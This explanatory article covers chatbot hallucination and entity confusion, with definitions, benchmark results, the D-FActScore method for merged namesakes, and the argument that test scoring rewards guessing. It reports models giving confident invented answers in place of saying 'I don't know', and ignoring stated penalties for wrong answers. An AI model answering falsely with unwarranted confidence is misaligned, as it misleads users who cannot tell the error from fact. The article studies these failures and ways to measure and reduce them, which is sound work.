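# Why chatbots hallucinate and confuse similar names, and what fine-tuning can do about it

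## What is a hallucination, and how is a chatbot trained?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. The text is fluent and often right, but sometimes it is false and reads just as well. In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot who Barbara McClintick is, meaning a plant pathologist with a dozen papers on barley rust. The chatbot replies that Barbara McClintick was an American geneticist who discovered in maize that genes can change their place on a chromosome, and that she won a Nobel Prize for it in 1983. These facts are about Barbara McClintock and are all false of the pathologist, but nothing in the reply gives the user a reason to check.

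That reply is a hallucination. McClintick and McClintock are two *entities*, which are particular things that have names, such as people, companies, places, drugs or products. *Entity confusion* means giving one entity the facts that belong to another, or merging two entities into one. These two names differ by one letter; entities with exactly the same name are *namesakes*. The chatbot looked nothing up, so its reply came from *stored knowledge*, the facts a model can produce from its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts). It could also have declined to answer, which researchers call *abstention*.

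### What counts as a hallucination

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". NIST, the US standards agency, instead uses "confabulation" in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) for false content that a system presents confidently. The term also covers output that departs from the prompt or contradicts what the system wrote earlier. According to a footnote, some commenters objected that "hallucination" attributes human traits to a machine.

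Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve the word "hallucination" for wrong answers that show no sign of doubt. "I am not sure, but she may be a geneticist" would not count even if it were wrong, because it warns the reader. They divide the remaining errors by asking the same question again in other words, or with other instructions or settings, without adding hints. If any version brings out the right answer, the fact was reachable in the model's weights, and they call the error a semantic illusion. If every version fails and none expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation, a narrower use of the word than NIST's. The term "semantic illusion" comes from an old trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two" although they know that the ark was Noah's. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the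 labels depend on how hard the tester tries, since one more rewording can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse.

*Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 per cent of them are correct.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "hallucination" to machine translation, where researchers used it for translations unrelated to the source sentence. People working on automatic summaries then applied it to anything the original document did not support, even if it was true. Two related terms date from that period. As *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines them, an output is *faithful* if it sticks to the supplied source and *factual* if it agrees with the world. When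 chatbots began answering questions without a source document, the everyday meaning of "hallucination" shifted towards "false about the world". *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) keeps both senses as the two main categories in its classification.

A chatbot's answer can be true without being faithful to its source, or faithful without being true. Suppose the user gives the chatbot McClintick's staff page and asks for a summary. If the summary adds that she studied in Leeds, which is true but not on the page, it is unfaithful. If the page wrongly credits her with a Nobel Prize and the summary repeats that, the summary is faithful but false. Developers test for truth and faithfulness separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 measures "input hallucination", in which the model misrepresents a file, a tool's output or an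 earlier message from the user. It has a different test for factual hallucination, in which the model answers questions without any search. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) is stricter and treats factuality and hallucination as different concepts. On that view, factuality has to be checked against an outside authority, while hallucination depends on whether the answer matches the evidence the model was supposed to use.

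Liu and colleagues try to get all of this into one formula. Whoever judges an output has to choose a reference world $W$, which may be a document, a database or the real world, and a policy $P$ for what wins when sources conflict. For an input $x$ and an output $y$ that makes the set of claims $C(y)$, the output hallucinates exactly when

$$\exists\, c \in C(y) \ \text{ such that } \ T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false},$$

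where $T$ marks each claim as true, false or unknown. Their example is a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Judged against the passage, that is a hallucination; judged against the real world, it is correct. The formula does not settle which world to use, but it does force anyone who counts hallucinations to state their choice. It is also narrower than ordinary usage, since a claim that comes out as "unknown" does not count. An unsupported remark in a summary therefore escapes, unless the judge also treats the document as complete.

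A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported by any source it was given. This broader definition suits entity confusion better, because models confuse entities both with and without a document.

Some people think the word covers too much. Willison (2025), in *Is the LLM response wrong, or have you just failed to iterate*, quotes Mike Caulfield, who writes about checking claims online and calls the term "nearly worthless". Caulfield complains that it used to mean things made up out of nothing, and that people now use it for any error or imperfect summary. His example was a search chatbot that had correctly summarised web pages containing misinformation. An earlier note in Willison's *36 posts tagged “hallucinations”* describes a similar case, in which Google's AI overview announced a nonexistent sequel to the film *Encanto*, using details from a wiki of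 fan-made ideas. Readers objected that the model had only summarised what the search system gave it. Willison agreed, but held the system as a whole responsible because it had told people something untrue. That seems fair, and the distinction matters for fixing such errors, because better stored knowledge helps with a bad web page only if the model disregards the page.

### Five kinds of error

Sorted by what went wrong with the content, the errors fall roughly into these kinds:

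- Pure invention: in an example from Huang and colleagues, building the Eiffel Tower wipes out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed.
- A fact moved from one entity to another: Thomas Edison gets the credit for the telephone, which belongs to Alexander Graham Bell.
- Two namesakes merged: Michael Jordan wins six basketball championships and then teaches machine learning at Berkeley.
- A similar term mistaken for another: a question about mitosis, ordinary cell division, gets a description of meiosis, the division that produces eggs and sperm.
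- An answer to a question that was not asked: told to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, the chatbot replies that the capital is Paris.

These categories overlap. The McClintick reply attributes facts about one entity to another, but it is also a decent answer about McClintock to a question about McClintick.

Published schemes classify hallucinations differently. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes eleven types, with separate ones for invented things ("fabricated entity"), invented claims about real things ("fictional attribution") and doing a different task from the one requested. However, it groups confusion between individuals with muddled time periods, omitted details and reversed causes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) has a class called misattribution, for content credited to the wrong source or person. *Mycelium* (2026) compares several older schemes, including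 FRANK, which was made for summaries, and FAVA-Bench. Both have a class for wrong entities. None of these schemes has a separate class for merged namesakes, so a count of "entity errors" doesn't show how many came from mixed-up names.

### From text to tokens to layers

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into *tokens*, pieces from a fixed vocabulary that typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands. Common words are usually single tokens. Rarer words, including many surnames, are split into several. For example, "McClintock" might become "Mc", "Clint" and "ock", and "McClintick" might become "Mc", "Clint" and "ick", though the exact cuts vary from model to model. Each token has a number, and the model computes with numbers from there on.

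Most chatbots use a design called the transformer, which is a stack of layers. A *layer* is a stage of processing that takes in a list of numbers for every token in the text, revises each list, and passes the results to the next layer. Large models have dozens of layers, similar in structure but with different weights.

A token's *representation* at a given layer is its list of numbers at that layer, often thousands long. At the bottom of the stack, the representation of "ick" is much the same in any text. Further up, it also reflects the words that came before, so it can represent the end of a particular person's name.

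*Attention* is the part of a layer that carries information between tokens. For each token, it computes how much weight to give that token and each one before it, then adds in a mixture of their information in those proportions. The last fragment of a surname can therefore pick up information from the first name, or from the word "barley" two sentences earlier.

The *feed-forward block* usually comes after attention and handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's representation by a large table of weights, applies a simple function that damps some of the results, multiplies by another table, and adds the outcome to the representation. These tables usually contain most of a layer's weights.

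After the last layer, the model converts the representation of the latest token into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A reply of two hundred tokens takes two hundred such steps. Because of the randomness, the same question can get different replies.

### The stages of training

At the start the weights are random and the output is gibberish. *Pretraining* gives the model its command of language and nearly all of its stored knowledge. The training program feeds it a very large collection of text and, at each position, compares its prediction with the token that actually follows. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

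$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token $x_t$. If the text runs "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, that position adds about 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01 it adds about 4.6, and the adjustment is correspondingly larger. Truth appears nowhere in the formula. As OpenAI points out, the statements in the collection carry no labels of true or false, and the model sees only examples of fluent text.

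Anthropic says it trained Claude Fable 5.1 on public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The model's knowledge stops at June 2026, so its weights contain no information about later events unless someone trains it further.

A pretrained model continues text, so it does not reliably answer questions. Given one question, it may well write three more, as if continuing a page of exam problems. *Fine-tuning*, which means further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards, turns the model into an assistant. This process usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which people assemble pairs of an instruction and a good response, and the model learns to reproduce the responses. Training uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, commonly computed over the response alone. Companies also use this method to train a finished model on their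 own documents.

In *reinforcement learning* the model writes its own answers, and the training program shifts the weights towards those that score higher. The scores can come indirectly from people. In the version Huang and colleagues describe, human raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and its predictions serve as the scores. For mathematics or code, a program can often check the result directly. Developers also use this stage to train models to work through a problem before replying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that produce a long internal chain of thought and learn through reinforcement to try different strategies and recognise mistakes. The model's behaviour depends a good deal on what the scores favour, especially on whether a guess earns more than "I don't know".

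After that, the weights stay fixed while people use the chatbot. It can still use facts missing from its weights if they appear in the prompt, which is the text the model receives before it starts to write. In *retrieval grounding*, the system turns the user's question into a search, fetches passages from the web or a private collection, and adds them to the prompt with the question. Attention can then draw on these passages like any other earlier text. This alone could fix the problem for McClintick, as long as the search returns pages about her and not about McClintock.

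## How often do current chatbots get facts and names wrong?

Error rates depend heavily on how hard the questions are and on how testers count "I don't know". Models with similar accuracy can also have very different error rates. OpenAI tested two of its older models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and found that one got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, while the other got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong.

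*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test that counts wrong answers and abstentions separately. Its 6,000 questions, drawn from academic and industry sources, test stored knowledge on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences, and the humanities and social sciences. The researchers work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers.

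The test's questions are hard. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Chatbots probably do much better on everyday questions, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often a typical user will encounter an error.

In October 2026 the company moved to version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it for that reason alone. Some of the questions are public, so models could have learned the answers in training, but this doesn't seem to have affected scores much. Across 86 models, scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

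### What a "hallucination rate" of 86 per cent means

Most people would take a hallucination rate to be the share of answers that are false. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it differently, as "the proportion of incorrect answers out of all non-correct responses". Suppose that out of $N$ questions a model gets $R$ right, $W$ wrong and $P$ partly right, and declines $D$. The three published figures are then

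$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{R}{N}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{W}{W+P+D}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{R-W}{N}.$$

The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model fails to get right. According to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the original test in April 2026, at 57 per cent, but its reported hallucination rate was 86 per cent. Of the 43 questions in every 100 that it failed to get right, it answered about 37 wrongly (86 per cent of 43), and it declined to answer or was partly right on the other 6.

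GPT-5.5 answered about 37 per cent of the questions wrongly. It gave definite answers to about 94 per cent, so about 39 per cent of its definite answers were false. The 86 per cent figure covers only the questions that the model did not get right. It gave wrong answers to 86 per cent of those and abstained on the rest.

People misread low rates in the same way. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that the Google model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". The same article says Carbon is one of the models that answer at least 45 per cent of questions correctly. If so, its wrong answers came to at most 4.2 per cent of the remaining 55 per cent, or about 2.3 per cent of all questions, so the misreading makes the model look worse than it was.

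A low rate can also mean that a model hardly answers anything. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have a hallucination rate of zero. On an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1 per cent. It has about a billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy generally rises with size among models with downloadable weights, so MiniCPM5-1B could probably answer few questions correctly and declined nearly all the rest. By contrast, *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first for accuracy and net score but only fifteenth on hallucination rate.

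### The leading models in late 2026

The table gives results on version 1.1 for models at high or maximum effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it replies. Values marked ≈ are calculated from Artificial Analysis's published figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | ≈12% | ≈9% | ≈57% | 67 |
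| GPT-6.2 Astra | ≈65–79% | ≈12–21% | ≈9–14% | 59% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | ≈65% | ≈17% | ≈17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | ≈5% | ≈37% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | ≈2% | ≈50% | 4% | 46 |

The row for GPT-6.2 Astra has ranges because Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the model's hallucination rate but, for accuracy, only its rank, second to Claude Fable 5.2. Its accuracy should therefore be between Opus 5.5's and Fable 5.2's. The figures for Opus 5.5 and the two Gemini models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

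Some of Fable 5.2's answers may come from another Claude model, because Anthropic's Fable models can pass on questions that trigger a safety filter. When Artificial Analysis tested the earlier Fable 5, this happened in about 8 per cent of tasks across its whole set of tests, mostly on scientific questions.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon do well in different ways. Fable 5.2 answers far more questions correctly than Carbon, but when it doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time, whereas Carbon usually declines to answer. Excluding partly right answers, about 13 per cent of Fable 5.2's definite answers are false, compared with about 7 per cent of Carbon's and 4 per cent of Argon's.

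Which model is more reliable depends on how much a wrong answer matters. The net score adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, which puts Fable 5.2 well ahead. If a wrong answer lost three points instead, Fable 5.2, Carbon and Argon would be roughly level, at about 43, 44 and 42. If it lost five, Argon would lead with about 38, and Fable 5.2 would drop to about 19. Someone looking up drug doses could therefore reasonably pick a different model from someone brainstorming quiz questions.

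The hallucination rate also varies between versions and settings. It nearly tripled from Google's Argon to Carbon, from 4 to 11 per cent, but Carbon gave about ten more right answers per hundred questions and only two or three more wrong ones. At medium effort, Carbon's rate falls to 4 per cent. OpenAI's rate rose from 50 per cent for GPT-6 Astra to 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, but without both models' accuracy figures it is impossible to tell whether the newer model gives more wrong answers overall.

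It is harder to tell how often Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, gets facts wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranks it third for general ability and discusses its coding, visual reasoning and cost, but not its factual recall. 凤凰网's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, says Google claims that Neon had the company's lowest hallucination rate yet in internal tests with Antigravity, Google's coding tool. That may well be true, but success in a coding tool is weak evidence of how well a model recalls facts.

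Anthropic also runs its own factual tests, including a set of difficult questions called 100Q-Hard. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the company's April 2026 system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model got 60.1 per cent right and was unsure on 12.9 per cent, which leaves 27 per cent wrong.

### True sentences about the wrong person

These tests measure how often answers are wrong, but not whether a wrong answer would be true of someone else. If a chatbot said McClintick won a Nobel Prize, AA-Omniscience would count that the same as an invented prize.

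A longer answer can also be false as a whole even when every sentence in it is true of someone. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of Dick Hanley. Wikipedia has an Olympic swimmer of that name (1936–2022) and an American football coach (1894–1970). Llama-13b-chat, a small model from Meta, wrote a biography that merged them into one man who was born in 1936, swam for the University of Michigan and died in 1970.

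A common method of scoring biographies, FActScore, misses this completely. It splits a text $y$ into a list $A_y$ of "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and checks every fact separately against a source $C$, such as Wikipedia:

$$\text{FActScore}(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbf{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C].$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 otherwise. Wikipedia supports every statement in the merged biography as a fact about one Hanley or the other, so the biography scores 100 per cent.

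Chiang and Lee's version, D-FActScore, first sorts the facts into groups $A_{y,1}, A_{y,2}, \dots$ according to whom a reader would take them to be about. Two facts go into the same group if a reader with no outside knowledge might think that they concern the same person. The scorer then finds the real person who best fits each group and checks the whole group against that person's page alone, written $C_i^*$:

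$$\text{D-FActScore}(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{i}\ \sum_{a \in A_{y,i}} \mathbf{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C_i^*].$$

Here is a four-sentence version of the Hanley biography under both scorings. A reader would take all four sentences to be about one man, so they form one group, and the swimmer fits it best.

| Sentence | FActScore (any page) | D-FActScore (swimmer's page) |
|---|---|---|
| Dick Hanley was born on 19 February 1936. | supported | supported |
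| He won an Olympic medal. | supported | supported |
| He attended the University of Michigan. | supported | supported |
| He died on 16 December 1970. | supported | not supported |
| **Score** | **100%** | **75%** |

If the last sentence had been "Another Dick Hanley, a football coach, died on 16 December 1970", a reader would understand that the text described two people. The facts would form two groups, and the text would score 100 per cent both ways.

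An invented date of death would also bring D-FActScore down to 75 per cent, so you can't distinguish confusion from invention by that score alone. An invented date lowers both scores, while merging two people's facts lowers only D-FActScore, so the gap between the scores is more informative. Chiang and Lee interpret this gap as a model's tendency to mix people up.

To measure it, they took 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list different subjects with the same name. Each name belonged to 4.6 entities on average. For each one they retrieved five short Wikipedia passages, gave them to a model and asked for a biography based only on those passages. Three hired annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

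| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The last two columns are averages per biography. ChatGPT usually wrote about the namesakes separately, whereas Llama nearly always wrote what looked like one person's biography, often mixing in facts about several people. Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama tended to copy sentences straight from the passages, which kept the individual facts accurate, while Tulu copied less but was better at telling the namesakes apart.

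They also scored biographies for all 500 names automatically, using GPT-3.5 to group the facts. This method gave scores up to 8 points higher than the annotators did, but it ranked the three models in the same order. Llama with 70 billion weights scored 86.4 per cent, only slightly above the 86.0 per cent of the version with 13 billion. Adding worked examples with ambiguous names to the prompt did not reliably help either. When the passages covered several people but the biography covered only one, that person was the most viewed on Wikipedia only about half the time, so the models were not simply defaulting to the most famous namesake.

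Checking citations doesn't solve the problem, because each sentence of a merged biography can cite a page that fully supports it even when no single person matches the whole biography.

These models are from 2023, and current ones may do much better. The experiment also gave them documents, so it shows how they handled passages about several people with the same name, not how well they distinguish such people using only their stored knowledge.

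### Is there a rate for confused names?

*AMBENCH* (2025) tests the more basic skill of recognizing that a word is a person's name. Its roughly 60,000 test points use real names that are one letter away from a place, a mineral or a disease. Models overlook such names more often than ordinary ones. That matters for a program that removes names from medical records, for example, but overlooking a name is a different mistake from attributing one person's career to another.

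Researchers tried another approach in 2026. They extracted from a model a knowledge base, which is a large structured collection of facts about entities, and checked which entities it had wrongly merged or split. This comes closer to the problem, since a merged entry combines different entities in the model's stored knowledge. But the number of faulty entries doesn't give the chance that a user's question gets an answer about the wrong person, because some entries may concern people hardly anyone asks about.

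No test has yet measured how often Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 confuse one entity with another. Fable 5.2 answered about 12 per cent of the AA-Omniscience questions wrongly, so confusion can't have caused wrong answers to more than that share of the test. But Artificial Analysis chose the topics for their economic relevance, not for similar names. The rate could be a good deal higher on questions about people like McClintick, whose name resembles that of someone much more famous.

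## Why does a model answer when it does not know?

In November 2025 researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials do not match. A real PGGB is the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the chatbots said it did not know or asked what the question was about.

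Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use this example to introduce a general explanation in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). *Nature* published the paper in April 2026, after a preprint in September 2025, and three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI. The paper argues that a pretrained model will make some false statements even when its training text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. Fine-tuning could teach the model to abstain on such facts, but developers mostly judge models by tests on which guessing scores better than answering "I don't know".

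### Writing true sentences is at least as hard as recognising them

If a model cannot distinguish someone's birthday from the other 364 dates in a year, it cannot reliably write the correct date. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing the task of writing an answer with the task of judging whether an answer is correct.

A finite set of plausible texts consists of valid texts, $V$, and errors, $E$. The training text follows a probability distribution $p$ that gives every error zero probability. The model generates text from its own distribution, $\hat p$.

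The judging task is a yes/no test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid texts drawn from $p$, and half are errors picked at random from $E$. To make the model take this test, count its verdict as "valid" if it gives the text a probability above $1/|E|$, and as "error" otherwise. Theorem 1 then connects the two tasks:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta .$$

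- $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own output that is false.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of Is-It-Valid items that it misjudges.
- $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid texts and errors. For birthdays their ratio is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
- $\delta$ is a measure of poor calibration. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above $1/|E|$. Then $\delta$ is the difference between how often such texts occur in $p$ and how often the model writes them.

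In a made-up case, the plausible texts are the 36,500 statements that assign one of 365 birthdays to one of 100 people. The 100 true statements each have a probability of 1 per cent in the training distribution, and the other 36,400 are errors. A model has learned 80 of the birthdays and gives each of those true statements the same 1 per cent. It spreads the remaining 20 per cent evenly over all 7,300 possible statements about the other 20 people.

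Each of those 7,300 statements falls just below the threshold, so the model classifies them all as errors. It is wrong about the 20 true ones, which make up a tenth of the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 0.1. The 80 birthdays it has learned make up 80 per cent of both the training distribution and its own output, so $\delta$ is zero. The theorem then implies that at least $2 \times 0.1 - 100/36{,}400$, or 19.7 per cent, of what the model writes must be false. The actual figure is 19.9 per cent rather than 20, because a random date is occasionally right.

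The proof handles the two kinds of misjudgement separately. If the model rates an error above the threshold, it writes that error with a probability of more than $1/|E|$. The error's chance of appearing in the test is half of $1/|E|$, so each such misjudgement adds at least twice as much to the model's rate of writing errors as to its rate of misjudgements on the test.

The other kind is a valid text that the model rates below the threshold. Everything in $p$ is valid, so all the low-rated text in $p$ counts as misjudged. The model generates low-rated text as often as it occurs in $p$, to within $\delta$. At most $|V|$ of those texts are valid, and each has a probability of no more than $1/|E|$, so together they make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's total output. The rest of the low-rated text it generates must be errors.

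If a model said "I don't know" about the 20 unfamiliar people in the example, $\delta$ would rise to 0.2 and the guaranteed error rate would fall to zero. Pretraining discourages this answer because a model that gives dates almost no probability incurs a large loss whenever a date follows a new name in the training text.

Kalai and colleagues also have a more general argument. Suppose you multiply the probabilities of all the high-rated texts by the same factor, then rescale all probabilities to add up to 1. As the factor moves away from 1, the loss initially changes at a rate of magnitude $\delta$. So if $\delta$ were not zero, a small adjustment would lower the loss, and training should already have made that adjustment if the model is flexible enough.

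### Facts that appear only once

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the theorem leads to an estimate based on the training text alone. Let $N$ be the number of training examples, each a question with its answer, and let $sr$ be the share of them whose question gets an answer nowhere else in the collection. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta ,$$

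where $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to question $c$. For large collections and well-calibrated models, everything after $sr$ is small. Hence the paper's rule of thumb that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

Suppose a collection states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements are about people whose birthday appears only once. The second term is $2/364$, or about 0.5 percentage points, and the third is about 1.5 points. With perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 18 per cent. With only a million statements, the third term would be nearly 12 points, and this minimum would drop to about 8 per cent.

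The model might have memorised the one-off facts, so its errors need not be about them. These facts matter because they indicate how much is missing from the training data. The same method, which goes back to Alan Turing, works for counting bird species in a wood. If a fifth of the sightings so far are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is also about a fifth. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes an idealised learner that memorises every answer it has seen and picks at random for the rest. In the birthday example, its error rate would be at most about 20.1 per cent, so the lower limit is close to what a learner can achieve.

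Little-known names are the worst case because facts about them appear in the training text once or never and can't be worked out from other facts. Albert Einstein's birthday appears many times, while a private person's may appear only in a single obituary. But the model has learned from thousands of obituaries what kind of phrase comes next, so it can write a fluent sentence with a wrong date in it. OpenAI's preprint describes asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the preprint's lead author, and telling it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

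The argument predicts an error about McClintick but not which error. In this mathematical setting the answers to different questions are independent, so similar names have no effect on one another. If a chatbot knew nothing about her, inventing a career for her and giving her McClintock's would both be consistent with the theorem.

Models also make errors when there is a pattern they are poorly suited to capture. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only the words "out of", so it cannot choose reliably between "her mind" and "his mind". It must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

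Counting letters is a modern example. DeepSeek-V3 was asked in ten trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered two or three, probably in part because it received the word as multi-letter tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE". DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

### Why guessing pays

All this applies to the pretrained model. Fine-tuning can teach a model to say "I don't know", so Kalai and colleagues need another explanation for why chatbots still guess.

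*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that models guess because of how tests are scored. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, abstaining is never the best choice, because some answer always has at least a small chance of being right. Of the ten widely used tests the paper examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, graders score replies out of 10. Its guidelines suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair one that may contain factual errors or hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a partly invented answer.

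Kalai and colleagues compared OpenAI's o4-mini, which answers nearly every question, with GPT-5-mini, which often abstains, on SimpleQA. The two models had very different error rates but similar accuracy, with o4-mini ahead at 20.6 per cent against 16.0. When the researchers told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8 per cent right and o4-mini 20.2 per cent, so o4-mini's lead had come from guessing.

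The remedy they propose is to give credit for abstaining. Let a right answer earn 1, a wrong one 0, and "I don't know" a reward $t$ between 0 and 1. If the chance of being right is $q$, answering earns $q$ on average and abstaining earns $t$. It therefore pays to answer only when

$$q > t .$$

Ordinary accuracy is the case $t = 0$, where any guess is worth making. A reward for abstaining is also equivalent to a penalty for errors. Subtract $t$ from all three scores and divide by $1-t$, which does not change which choice is best. A right answer still earns 1, abstaining now earns 0, and a wrong answer costs

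$$L = \frac{t}{1-t} .$$

For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$. (The preprint mistakenly gives 2.) A model that is exactly 75 per cent sure has an expected score of $0.75 \times 1 - 0.25 \times 3 = 0$, the same as for abstaining. If a model's best guess at PGGB has a 5 per cent chance of being right, guessing gains 0.05 points on average under accuracy scoring but loses 2.8 points on average with a penalty of 3.

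India's engineering and medical entrance exams have penalized wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Candidates know the rule before they start, and Kalai and colleagues want models to be told it too. In an *open rubric*, the prompt states how the test scores errors and abstentions, so a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it is not.

### An experiment with stated penalties

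The researchers compared the two kinds of scoring by giving all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple consistency check, in which the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer, and if not, it says "I don't know".

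The table shows the results when the prompt did not mention scoring. The error rates are calculated from the paper's rounded scores.

| Model | Right | Right with check | Wrong | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | ≈28% | ≈9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | ≈44% | ≈14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | ≈47% | ≈15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | ≈30% | ≈20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and about a third for Claude. Every model also lost some correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

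With a penalty of 1, the check looks good for every model. Stating the penalty in the prompt also helped, even without the check:

| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Not stated, with check | Stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

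Kalai and colleagues report that with open rubrics the check helps at every penalty, including zero. At zero, however, they used a different procedure, in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains. The gain there therefore did not come from abstaining, which cannot improve accuracy. The result shows that a developer can use one system for both purposes if the system is given the rule that applies.

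At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt stated the penalty. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means more than a quarter of a model's definite answers were wrong.

Some newer models would do better, at least on different questions. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.2 keeps a positive score when the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. With a 9-point penalty, its score would drop to about −29, while the more cautious Gemini 4 Argon would score about 30.

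### Do models adjust to the stakes?

The four models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found even less response in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, which varied the stated penalty for wrong answers from 0.1 to 100 on three sets of science, mathematics and general academic questions. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99 per cent sure. The models still answered almost everything, and explicitly telling them to use their own confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

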